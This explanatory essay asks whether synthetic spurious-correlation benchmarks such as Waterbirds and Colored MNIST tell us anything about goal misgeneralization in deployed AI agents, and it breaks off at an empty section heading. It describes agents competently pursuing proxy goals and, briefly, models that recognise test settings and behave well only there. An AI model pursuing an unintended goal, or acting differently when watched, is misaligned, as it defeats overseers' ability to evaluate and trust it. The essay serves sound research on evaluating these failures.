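# Whether results on synthetic spurious-correlation benchmarks transfer to misgeneralization in deployed agents

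## What is inferred from a benchmark about an agent

A machine-learning model can learn the wrong thing from its training examples. If most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, a model can sort the training pictures quite well by landscape, but it will fail on a cow standing on a beach. This example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Researchers call the link between cow and pasture a spurious correlation, meaning an association that helps prediction in the training data but fails or reverses elsewhere. The problem also occurs in practice. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) cites several cases, including chest X-ray classifiers that relied on scanner features that did not carry over to new hospitals.

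To study this failure under controlled conditions, researchers use constructed benchmarks, which are datasets and game environments built with a known misleading feature and a test in which that feature stops working. People who worry about AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human oversight, are interested in the results because they want to know whether an agent will pursue the goal its developers intended or another goal that looked the same during training. Whether the benchmarks are good evidence on that question depends on what exactly one wants to conclude.

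### Birds, digits and parcels

The best-known constructed benchmark is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". The backgrounds show either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. The smallest of the four combinations of label and background, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the background doesn't predict the label.

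The usual way to train a classifier is to minimize its average error over the training examples. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), or "ordinary training" here. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image network this way and got an average test accuracy of 97.3%, with the four groups (combinations of label and misleading feature) weighted as in the training data. The worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the model handles worst, was 60.0%.

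Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can rank two programs differently, as an invented example shows. A depot sorts 1,000 parcels into fragile and sturdy. Of these, 480 are fragile with blue tape, 480 are sturdy without it, 20 are fragile without tape and 20 are sturdy with it. A program that looks only at the tape sorts 960 parcels correctly, so its average accuracy is 96%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it gets every parcel in the two small groups wrong. A second program ignores the tape, scans the contents and sorts 90% of each group correctly, so it scores 90% on both measures. Anyone choosing by average accuracy would pick the first program. If new packers then put tape on half the parcels of each kind, the first program's accuracy falls to 50%, while the second's stays at 90%.

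Colored MNIST rewards a model even more for relying on the misleading feature during training. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and then coloured each image red or green. Colour agrees with the final label in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the images in the test set.

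Because a quarter of the labels are randomly flipped, a model that identifies every digit correctly can score no more than 75%, while a model that uses only colour scores between 80% and 90% in training. Ordinary training produced a model with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, where guessing would have given 50%. Arjovsky and colleagues also trained a model on greyscale versions of the images, and it scored 73.0% in the test. The digits were therefore legible, and the first model failed because it relied on colour.

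Colored MNIST and Waterbirds produce failures in different ways. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than digit shape does, so a model that minimizes average error should use it. In Waterbirds, the species determines the label regardless of the background. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified every training image correctly, including the 56 rare ones, but made errors on new images of the rare kind. Anyone who applies these benchmarks to an agent should probably say which kind of failure they expect from it.

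### A wrong goal, and the agents that might have one

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. This goal is a proxy that correlated with the intended goal in training and that the agent could learn instead.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In one, an agent in the video game CoinRun ran skilfully to the end of each level but ignored the coin that had earned its reward in training. They contrasted this with a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. Their definition applies to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended it to any learning system. Under their definition,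 the model must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. They do not require that the model represent a goal internally or "desire" to pursue one.

Deployed agents are much more complicated than a bird classifier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how they are built. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, images and other data, which gives it broad knowledge. They then train it further on selected examples, on rewards for answers that people prefer, and on rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Finally, they put the model inside a scaffold of prompts, tools, memory and other software that lets it browse the web, operate a computer and work through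 many steps towards a goal that a user has typed in.

An agent's training history may affect what it ends up pursuing. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then retrained many of them to reach a different one, comparing more than 100 such training sequences. Preferences for features of the first object survived the second round of training, even where the second object lacked those features, and reversing the order of the two rounds could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young deliberately used a toy setting, so their results can't be used to predict what a language model will do. However, a test with one round of training on one dataset cannot detect such an effect.

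### Five claims

Researchers differ widely in how much they conclude from a constructed benchmark. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) presents a method whose agent reached the coin in 71.7% of altered levels of the CoinRun game, against 59.1% for a standard agent and 55.5% for a crude policy of always moving right. The abstract presents this as a sign of how people could come to trust autonomous agents to serve human interests, even in new, high-stakes situations, though the paper's more modest conclusion calls success in one test environment a good start. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is much more cautious about image benchmarks. It describes Waterbirds and Colored MNIST as useful for clean experiments, but warns that robustness to such synthetic changes need not transfer to the changes found in real deployments.

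It is a long way from a score in a platform game to trust in a critical situation, and several distinct claims lie along it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) starts from the principle that one validates a particular claim, never a benchmark as such, and that stronger claims need more evidence. A benchmark result might serve to support any of these five:

1. The failure can occur.
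2. It occurs by a certain mechanism.
3. One training method prevents it better than another.
4. It will occur at a certain rate in use.
5. This particular agent has the intended goal.

One clear case is enough to show that a failure can occur, however rare it is. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When they then gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher output "What's 6?" before answering.

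A claim about mechanism also needs an experiment that changes only the supposed cause. The greyscale run on Colored MNIST comes close, since it removes colour and keeps the digits. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues more generally that causal claims have to meet causal requirements, and that a good robustness score alone does not meet them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods, using the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". The standard method draws the training mazes from a fixed distribution. The alternative uses an adversary that searches for mazes where the mouse has high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best achievable score. A mouse that goes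 to the corner regardless of where the cheese is has high regret exactly when the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

There is a proven result for each of the two training methods. Let α be the share of training mazes in which reaching the cheese and reaching the corner require different behavior. Let ε be the shortfall from the best score that is allowed in training, with scores running from 0 to 1. If α is no greater than ε, a mouse that always heads for the corner can count as well trained under the standard method. If training instead brings the worst-case regret to within ε of its minimum, the mouse cannot fall more than ε short of the best score in deployment, whatever the mix of mazes there. In grid-world experiments, the regret-based methods did better, though they sometimes still produced the wrong goal.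 The argument holds only if training can reach the mazes that distinguish the two goals and the reward is correct in those mazes. Both assumptions are much harder to grant for an agent that runs errands on the internet than for a mouse seeking cheese, and the ranking of the two methods could depend on them.

A constructed benchmark does not contain enough information to estimate how often an agent will fail in use. Overall accuracy is the sum of q_g × a_g over all groups, where a_g is the model's accuracy in group g and q_g is the share of cases that belong to that group. A benchmark gives estimates of a_g, but its makers chose q_g to suit the experiment. The tape reader scored 96% before the packers changed and 50% afterwards, although the program stayed the same. Forecasting failures in use requires knowing how often the misleading situations arise there and whether the accuracy within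 each group stays the same.

The last claim is about a single agent, and results about a training method are only indirect evidence for it, because even the best available method can produce an agent with the wrong goal. Sagawa and colleagues proposed training a model to minimize error on the worst-off group. With early stopping, this method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 86.0%, but the model still misclassified about one in seven images in that group.

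### Four premises

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends that anyone who draws a conclusion from a benchmark score break the inference into smaller steps, state the conditions for each, and look hardest at the weakest. Somebody who reasons from a classifier benchmark to the goal of a deployed agent relies on these premises:

1. The benchmark measures reliance on a proxy.
2. Reliance on a proxy in a classifier is the same kind of thing as a wrong goal in an agent.
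3. The causes at work in the benchmark are also at work in the agent.
4. The agent's behaviour in tests reveals its goal.

Premise 1 concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes this from external validity, which is how far a finding holds in other settings, and a benchmark can have either without the other. Even Waterbirds has a small flaw in its construct validity, because its makers labelled three landbird species as waterbirds, a known error that *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) had to correct for. A model that correctly classifies one of these birds as a landbird against a forest background is marked wrong, in the very group where the score matters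 most. More generally, Bell and colleagues found that methods that do well on one benchmark often do badly on another, which casts doubt on whether the benchmarks all measure the same property.

Even researchers who study wrong goals are guarded about premise 2. Langosco and colleagues wrote that goal misgeneralization can resemble a classifier's use of unreliable features, but that in a classifier it is difficult to separate a failure of capability from a failure of goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also see a similarity, but they describe the shortcut in an agent as a reward function and the shortcut in a classifier as a way of getting the answer. If a network calls a duck in a forest a landbird, one can say either that it has lost some of its ability to recognize ducks or that it is competently sorting backgrounds instead. The accuracy figure is consistent with both descriptions. Benchmarks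 built from games do not need this premise, because they already test an agent.

Premise 3 concerns external validity. Ordinary training already fails for different reasons on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, and a deployed agent has been through stages of training that neither dataset imitates. The main cause of failure on a benchmark might be weak in the agent, or a later stage of training might cancel its effect.

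On premise 4, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that several goals may fit a model's behaviour in a given setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so a model may behave well only in tests.

The claims do not all need the same premises. For results that come from a classifier, the requirements look roughly like this:

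| Claim about agents | Premises | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The failure can occur | 1, 2 | One clear case |
| It occurs by a certain mechanism | 1, 2, 3 | An experiment that changes only the supposed cause |
| One method prevents it better than another | 1, 2, 3 | Whatever the method requires, such as group labels or a correct reward in rare situations |
| It will occur at a certain rate in use | 1, 2, 3, 4 | How often misleading situations arise in use |
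| This agent has the intended goal | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Evidence that the method worked in this agent |

The first three rows do not need premise 4 because Shah and colleagues' definition is based on behaviour. Under this definition, the model's behaviour in a particular setting must be consistent with a goal, but what it would do elsewhere is left open. Predicting failures in deployment and judging an agent's goal both require inferences beyond the test setting.

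The inference needs all four premises, and if each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. The separate steps may also fail to combine, which is the danger in the title of *When benchmark inferences do not compose*. The evidence for each step may concern a different kind of system. At present, the support for premise 1 comes largely from image classifiers, and the best demonstrations of wrong goals come from small agents in games. Good evidence about both kinds of system does not add up to evidence about a language model with a browser.

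A developer can shorten the argument by testing the deployed agent itself. The argument then depends only on premises 1 and 4, because nothing has to carry over from a classifier or from another system's training. If the agent competently pursues the proxy, that is strong evidence that it doesn't have the intended goal. If it passes, the developer has grounds to rule out only that proxy, and the agent may still have learned one that the test's makers didn't think of.

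## Whether the benchmarks agree with one another and with natural data

The first premise, that a benchmark measures reliance on a proxy, is easiest to test on classifiers, because researchers have run the same training methods on many datasets. If several benchmarks measure the same kind of reliance, the methods should rank in much the same order on all of them. The results should also help predict how the methods perform on natural data, where nobody planted the misleading feature.

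### The same methods in a different order

Bell and colleagues used the published scores of 22 methods for reducing reliance on misleading features to calculate how the methods' worst-group accuracies correlated between each pair of benchmarks. Accuracies on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with those on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognize blond hair and the misleading feature is gender. They correlated negatively with those on NICO++, which shows common objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock or dim light. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer of a network, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

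The average worst-group accuracy was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, but the methods varied about equally on both, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 percentage points. The disagreement therefore does not come from one benchmark's scores being too close together to rank reliably. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreements within WILDS, the collection of natural datasets that Koh and colleagues assembled. In Bell and colleagues' own results table, though, a different method, LISA, leads on Waterbirds with 87.0%, so the negative correlation across all the methods is stronger evidence than any one method's rank.

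To find out which benchmarks deserve trust, Bell and colleagues examined eight existing ones (their tables also cover Colored MNIST) against three requirements:

1. Ordinary training fails on the benchmark, so that accuracy differs between groups.
2. Different methods get different scores.
3. The benchmark agrees with similar benchmarks and disagrees with dissimilar ones, a property known as convergent validity.

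ImageNetBG is a set of photographs in nine broad classes, whose makers expected the backgrounds to mislead models. But after ordinary training, its group accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.65 percentage points, against 12.65 on Waterbirds and 35.68 on Colored MNIST, and the methods compared score about the same on it. A good score on ImageNetBG is therefore almost no evidence that a model ignores misleading features. The differences may be small partly because the version in this comparison has no background labels, so its groups are just the classes.

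### A measure of how much the misleading feature matters

Before anyone can check convergent validity, they need a way to tell which benchmarks are similar. A common choice is the mutual information between the label Y and the misleading feature A:

I(Y; A) = Σ P(y, a) log [P(y, a) / (P(y) P(a))]

The sum runs over all combinations of label and feature. It is zero if the two are independent and grows as one becomes a better predictor of the other. In the parcel depot described earlier, where the tape matches the label on 96% of parcels, the mutual information is 0.76 bits out of a possible 1. If the tape were the same brown as the boxes, the camera couldn't see it and it couldn't mislead any program, but the mutual information would still be 0.76 bits.

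Bell and colleagues wanted a statistic that also reflects how easily a particular model picks up the misleading feature, and how easily it learns the intended one. They train the same network twice. One copy, M_ERM, gets ordinary training. For the other, M_RW, each training example has a weight of N/N_g, where N is the size of the training set and N_g is the size of the example's group. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land has a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, while an image from a group that filled half the training set would have a weight of 2. The reweighted copy therefore pays a heavy price for judging by the background. They then compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the correct labels Y for the images X in the worst test group:

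K = log [P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM)]

If reweighting makes no difference, K is zero. If the ordinary copy gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.2 and the reweighted copy gives it 0.8, the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. A high K means the misleading feature accounts for much of the task's difficulty.

Several checks suggest that K behaves roughly as it should. When Bell and colleagues covered the backgrounds in Waterbirds with noise, K fell, because the background had become less useful. When they covered the birds instead, K rose. Mutual information did not change in either case. They also built Citybirds, which replaces the water and forest in Waterbirds with streets and fields, and it had the same K as the original, 1.32. In another new dataset, models had to tell animals from plants in photographs from Asia and Europe. The continent was correlated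 with the label, but a simple classifier could not recognize the continent better than chance, and K was only 0.22.

Bell and colleagues used K to test convergent validity. For each benchmark, they plotted its correlation with the others against the difference in K. On Waterbirds and Citybirds, the correlation fell by about 0.41 for each unit of difference, as one would hope. For ImageNetBG, the animals-and-plants set and MultiNLI, the line was nearly flat. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs in which negation words are associated with contradiction, but its creators never meant it as a test of spurious correlations. Bell and colleagues attribute the problem to its adoption for that purpose rather than to the dataset itself. Each line is fitted to only a handful of points, so the slopes are rough, and the boundary between a valid and an invalid benchmark involves some judgment. They kept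 MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, which has a slope of 0.15.

### Choosing the benchmark most like one's own problem

Two sound benchmarks can rank methods differently because they measure different things. A developer could then rely on whichever one resembles the problem at hand.

Waterbirds and NICO++ give this some support. *OoD-Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, in which the test data have features that the training data lack, from correlation shift, in which the same features go with different labels. Colored MNIST is an example of correlation shift. In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) measured a similar pair of quantities and found that, of the datasets they compared, theirs had the most change in what the inputs look like and the least change in how inputs relate to labels. Bell and colleagues' figures are consistent with this, since NICO++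 has the lowest K in their table (−0.47). A method that stops a network from judging birds by their backgrounds may well not help it recognize a familiar object in unfamiliar scenery.

To choose a method for a new dataset, Bell and colleagues propose calculating its K, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one, and compared it with two alternatives. The usual practice of picking the method with the best average over all benchmarks selects GroupDRO, the worst-group training method of Sagawa and colleagues. Averaging over only the valid benchmarks selects ReSample, which draws examples from rare groups more often. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

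| Test dataset | Best on average, all benchmarks | Best on average, valid benchmarks | Best on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 |
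| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 |

The recipe gives the best result, or ties for it, on five of the eight datasets, but the gains are small. Its mean over all eight is 71.8%, compared with 71.5% for the usual practice and 72.3% for averaging over valid benchmarks. The recipe ranks second because of its result on MetaShift, which has a K of 0.18. The nearest valid benchmark, Colored MNIST, has a K of 0.80, so the match was poor.

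The result on Citybirds is harder to explain by a mismatch between datasets, because Citybirds has the same kinds of birds, group sizes and K as Waterbirds. The best method on Waterbirds scored 88.5% on Citybirds, below the 89.5% of GroupDRO, the method that the usual practice would have chosen. This one-point difference could be noise. But if noise is as large as the differences between good methods, a developer cannot use even a perfectly matched benchmark to choose between them.

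Of the datasets in the table, Dollar Street is the closest to a practical problem. It contains photographs of household objects from homes around the world, sorted here into 42 classes and grouped by geographic region. Choosing the method based on NICO++, the closest benchmark, raised worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points over the usual practice. Bell and colleagues point out that Dollar Street has a low K, so spurious correlations are probably not its main difficulty, and methods that target them were unlikely to help much.

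Coarser conclusions are more consistent across benchmarks. GroupDRO, ReSample and two other methods that compensate for rare groups or classes had high and fairly stable scores across the benchmarks. Someone who only wants to know which family of methods to try first can rely on the existing benchmarks without much matching.

Matching becomes harder as the target gets further from a bird classifier. K requires group labels, so someone must already know what the misleading feature is. K also depends on the model. Bell and colleagues left CivilComments, a set of online comments, out of the matching test because its K came from a language model and could not be compared with the K of an image network. The only other language benchmark was MultiNLI, which they had already judged invalid. A developer who wanted to match a benchmark to a deployed agent would face both obstacles. A shared subject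 does not guarantee a good match either. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined question-answering test sets and found that they differed vastly in how well they estimated a model's robustness to known shortcuts.

### When a natural test cannot expose the problem

Early comparisons gave little reason to expect success on constructed benchmarks to carry over to natural data. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. It is a collection of seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, for testing how well models handle data from a new source. They tested nine algorithms and found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the state of the art on every dataset. In the same year, Taori and colleagues reported in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that robustness to synthetic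 changes, such as noise added to a photograph, often did not carry over to natural ones. WILDS then extended the comparison to ten real-world datasets. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that even methods that excelled on synthetic tasks still had large performance gaps on natural data.

The same pattern appears in research on forecasting a model's accuracy on new data without the correct labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared forecasting methods and found that most did well on synthetic image corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. This result counts against using benchmark scores to estimate how often a model will fail in use.

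Across many models tested on natural data, those with higher accuracy on data like the training set (in-distribution data) also tend to have higher accuracy on data from elsewhere (out-of-distribution data). If one plots the two accuracies against each other on a suitable scale, the models lie close to a rising line, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". This seems to support the view that spurious correlations matter little outside the laboratory. If models were gaining training accuracy by exploiting misleading features, one would expect some of the best performers in training to do worst elsewhere.

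Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025; ICLR 2026 poster) argue instead, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that the usual natural datasets cannot expose a model that relies on a misleading feature, because they do not contain changes that would make the feature harmful. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen et al. had earlier stated that for a test to expose such a model, the misleading correlation must reverse in the new data or its signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

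The parcel depot example shows why the size of the change matters. Suppose programs differ only in t, the share of parcels they sort by the tape, and they scan the contents of the rest. In training, the tape is right for 96% of parcels and scanning is right for 90%, so a program's accuracy is 0.90 + 0.06t. At a second depot, the tape is right with probability p and scanning works as before, so the accuracy is 0.90 + (p − 0.90)t. Plotting the second accuracy against the first gives a line with slope (p − 0.90)/0.06.

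If p is 0.93, the slope is +0.5. The tape is less reliable than before, but the programs that depend on it most are still the best at both depots, so the plot would show accuracy on the line. If p is 0.50, the slope is about −6.7, and the programs that looked best in training are now the worst. Results at the second depot reveal reliance on the tape only if p is below 0.90, where the tape is a worse guide than the contents.

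Colored MNIST easily meets this condition, because the link between colour and label reverses in the test images. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that, with the standard sets, the baseline algorithms did badly on the reversed set and well on the others. Adding a training set in which colour agreed with the label 70% of the time left this gap in place, but adding one in which the correlation was already reversed made it much smaller.

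Salaudeen and colleagues then audited the datasets in DomainBed and WILDS and found that most of them show accuracy on the line. They argue that these datasets are misspecified as tests of robustness to spurious correlations, even if their images are realistic. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a model trained to detect a collapsed lung. Many of the X-rays of patients with the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube will miss patients who haven't been treated yet. If the test images come from hospitals where the tube is just as common, relying on it won't noticeably lower the model's test accuracy.

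If a method in the early results beat ordinary training on Colored MNIST but not on a set of natural images, it may have failed to transfer, or the natural images may not have contained the problem it solves. We can't tell which from the scores alone. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that researchers look for datasets in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, has disrupted the old correlations.

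Accuracy on the line is an imperfect test of a benchmark. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to destroy the line, so its absence does not show that a benchmark is sound. The line can also appear when a benchmark does reveal reliance on a spurious feature. The calculation above assumed that all programs scan equally well. Suppose instead that each sorts half the parcels by the tape and that they differ in how well they scan. With p at 0.50, the better scanners do better at both depots, and the programs fall on a perfect rising line, although each loses 23 points because of the tape. There is also some doubt about whether the conditions are always necessary. The abstract of Salaudeen's paper calls them necessary and sufficient, while the announcement of Salaudeen's talk in MIT's *Autonomy Tea Talk* series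 calls them sufficient and "in some cases necessary". If they are only sufficient, a dataset that does not meet them might still reveal some reliance.

### Failures hidden in an average

A harmful change in part of a dataset can also be hidden by the average. Suppose p is 0.93 at the second depot because the tape is always right on four fifths of the parcels and right only 65% of the time on the rest. The line still rises over all parcels, but it falls steeply among that last fifth.

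In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such subsets in natural benchmarks. They trained between several hundred and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which out-of-distribution examples each model classified correctly. Their procedure, OODSelect, then searches for the subset of a given size with the lowest correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. They chose the subset using one set of models and measured the correlation using another, to avoid subsets that only fit the quirks of particular models.

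On chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, so for about three quarters of the images, the models that did better in training tended to do worse. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the correlation was 0.89 over all the images and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000, about 16% of the total. On PACS, which tests whether models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons can recognize sketches, the method found a clearly negative correlation on only about 6% of the images.

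A search for negative correlations will find some, so the controls matter. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, which suggests that OODSelect finds more than hard or mislabelled examples. The chest X-ray result also held when the models used to select the images and those used to measure the correlation came from different families of networks, though the effect changed in strength. It is less clear what the misleading features are. One category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common in the X-ray subset (68%) than in the full set (61%), but most of the datasets lack the records needed for such a comparison.

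OODSelect's results were very different for vision-language models, which answer questions about images and have trained on a large part of the internet. On the selected subsets, their in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies were strongly and positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness, because the models had not trained specifically on either set of data, or may have seen both, so "in-distribution" no longer has a clear meaning. The same problem applies to the language models in today's agents.

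### Training on many misleading features at once

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's mistakes instead of its training data. The researchers collected 11,225 questions about images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o helped pick out errors that a misleading feature might explain, such as an umbrella held in sunshine, which might lead a model to answer that it is raining. Human annotators narrowed these errors down to 194. For each one, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which removing the feature raised the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. Each case has one natural image and ten synthetic ones that contain the misleading feature.

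Fifteen vision-language models, current in 2024 and early 2025, all scored below the guessing rate of 40.7% on the natural images. The best reached 37.9%, although the same models scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. The low scores partly result from how the questions were selected, especially for GPT-4o, whose own errors supplied them. Still, the scores confirm that misleading features can fool large models outside purpose-built datasets.

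Yang and colleagues' training experiment matters more for the first premise. They trained two models on synthetic images and tested them on natural images with different misleading features, which is much closer to the hoped-for kind of transfer than a ranking of methods. On the unseen natural cases, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, and Llama 3.2 11B's rose from 41.6% to 80.0%. Training on natural images alone helped less, bringing Qwen to 45.6% and Llama to 59.2%, but there were ten times as many synthetic images, which may explain much of the difference.

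The same training lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, from 81.2% to 67.2% for Qwen and from 73.4% to 56.8% for Llama. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and that part of their earlier accuracy on ordinary questions had come from shortcuts. But every question in the synthetic training set had a tempting wrong answer, so the models may only have learned to avoid the most obvious option. That would also explain why they got better at questions of this kind and worse at ordinary ones.

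A further run makes it less likely that a rule of always rejecting the obvious answer fully explains the results. Yang and colleagues mixed ordinary questions into the training set, so that rule would have lowered the models' accuracy in training. Qwen still scored 64.8% on the unseen natural cases, well above its starting point, and 74.5% on ordinary questions. Some of the benefit and some of the damage therefore remained, but the held-out fifth contains only about 25 cases, too few to estimate the size of either reliably.

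In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced increasing numbers of ordinary training questions with ones containing misleading features, and accuracy on unseen cases rose. They attribute the gain to the greater variety of features, but the share of such questions also rose. If variety caused the gain, standard benchmarks such as Waterbirds and Colored MNIST are poorly suited to reproducing it, since each contains a single planted feature. A model can learn to ignore a background or a colour without learning to ignore other misleading features.

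## From a misleading feature to a wrong goal

A network that classifies birds by their backgrounds relies on a misleading feature, but it would be odd to say that it has the goal of sorting landscapes. The second premise treats relying on a misleading feature and having a wrong goal as the same kind of thing. Testing this premise requires knowing what else a wrong goal involves, and whether anyone has found it in a trained agent.

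### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues call the reward that an agent gets in training, R, its intended objective. An agent that misgeneralizes earns little of R in a new environment, apparently because it optimizes a different reward, R′, which they call its behavioural objective. It is difficult to establish that an agent is optimizing R′, because anything, even a falling stone, can be described as pursuing a goal.

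For a stricter test, they used a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that one can predict a system either from its mechanism or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Physics easily predicts a stone's path, whereas a "desire" to reach the ground would not explain the path's shape. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". Describing a Go-playing network by its mechanism takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is a short description that predicts much of its behavior.

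The method turns these two kinds of description into probabilities. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent is described by what it optimizes. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did. Then:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible rules d

The weight η is a prior, or how plausible each reward or rule was before anyone watched the system. A policy, which is an agent's learned way of choosing actions, misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. The most probable goal is the one with the largest product p(τ | R) η(R).

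An observer can recognize an agent's goal only if the surroundings vary enough. Suppose a delivery robot passes ten junctions and takes the turn towards the kitchen each time. If it is heading for the kitchen and makes a mistake at 10% of junctions, the probability of this record is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the kitchen was on the left every time, a robot that simply turns left with the same error rate would produce the record just as often. If the kitchen was on the left five times and on the right five times, the left-turning robot would produce it with a probability of only about 0.000006. A memorized list of ten turns would still fit, but there are 1,024 such lists, so each one has a low prior probability.

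In small grid worlds, the method gives sensible answers. Orseau and colleagues found that an object which turned whenever it met a wall was better described as a device. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent, so the method does not require agents to act optimally. Langosco and colleagues then applied the method to the two kinds of failure they wanted to separate. The probability of coming from an agent was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for paths that imitated a system that had memorized one route and wandered at random elsewhere. The researchers generated these paths by fixed rules, so the test shows that the definition can separate clear cases, but not that it works on trained networks.

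The definition is hard to apply in anything larger than a grid world. In the grid, every accessible square is a possible goal with equal weight. Nobody has a comparable list of goals for a video game, let alone an office, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. One way to calculate p(τ | R) would be to train a new agent for every possible reward and observe its behavior, but that would take far too much computation. In their video-game experiments, they therefore watched the agents and proposed a plausible goal for each.

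The definition helps with the bird classifier even without a calculation. The rule "answer 'waterbird' if there is water in the picture" fully describes a network that relies on backgrounds, and attributing a goal to the network would not help us predict anything more. Like the thermostat, the classifier has no behaviour that a goal explains more simply than a rule does. Only reacting to input doesn't rule out having a goal, since the Go network can play well that way too.

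### Coins, cheese and keys

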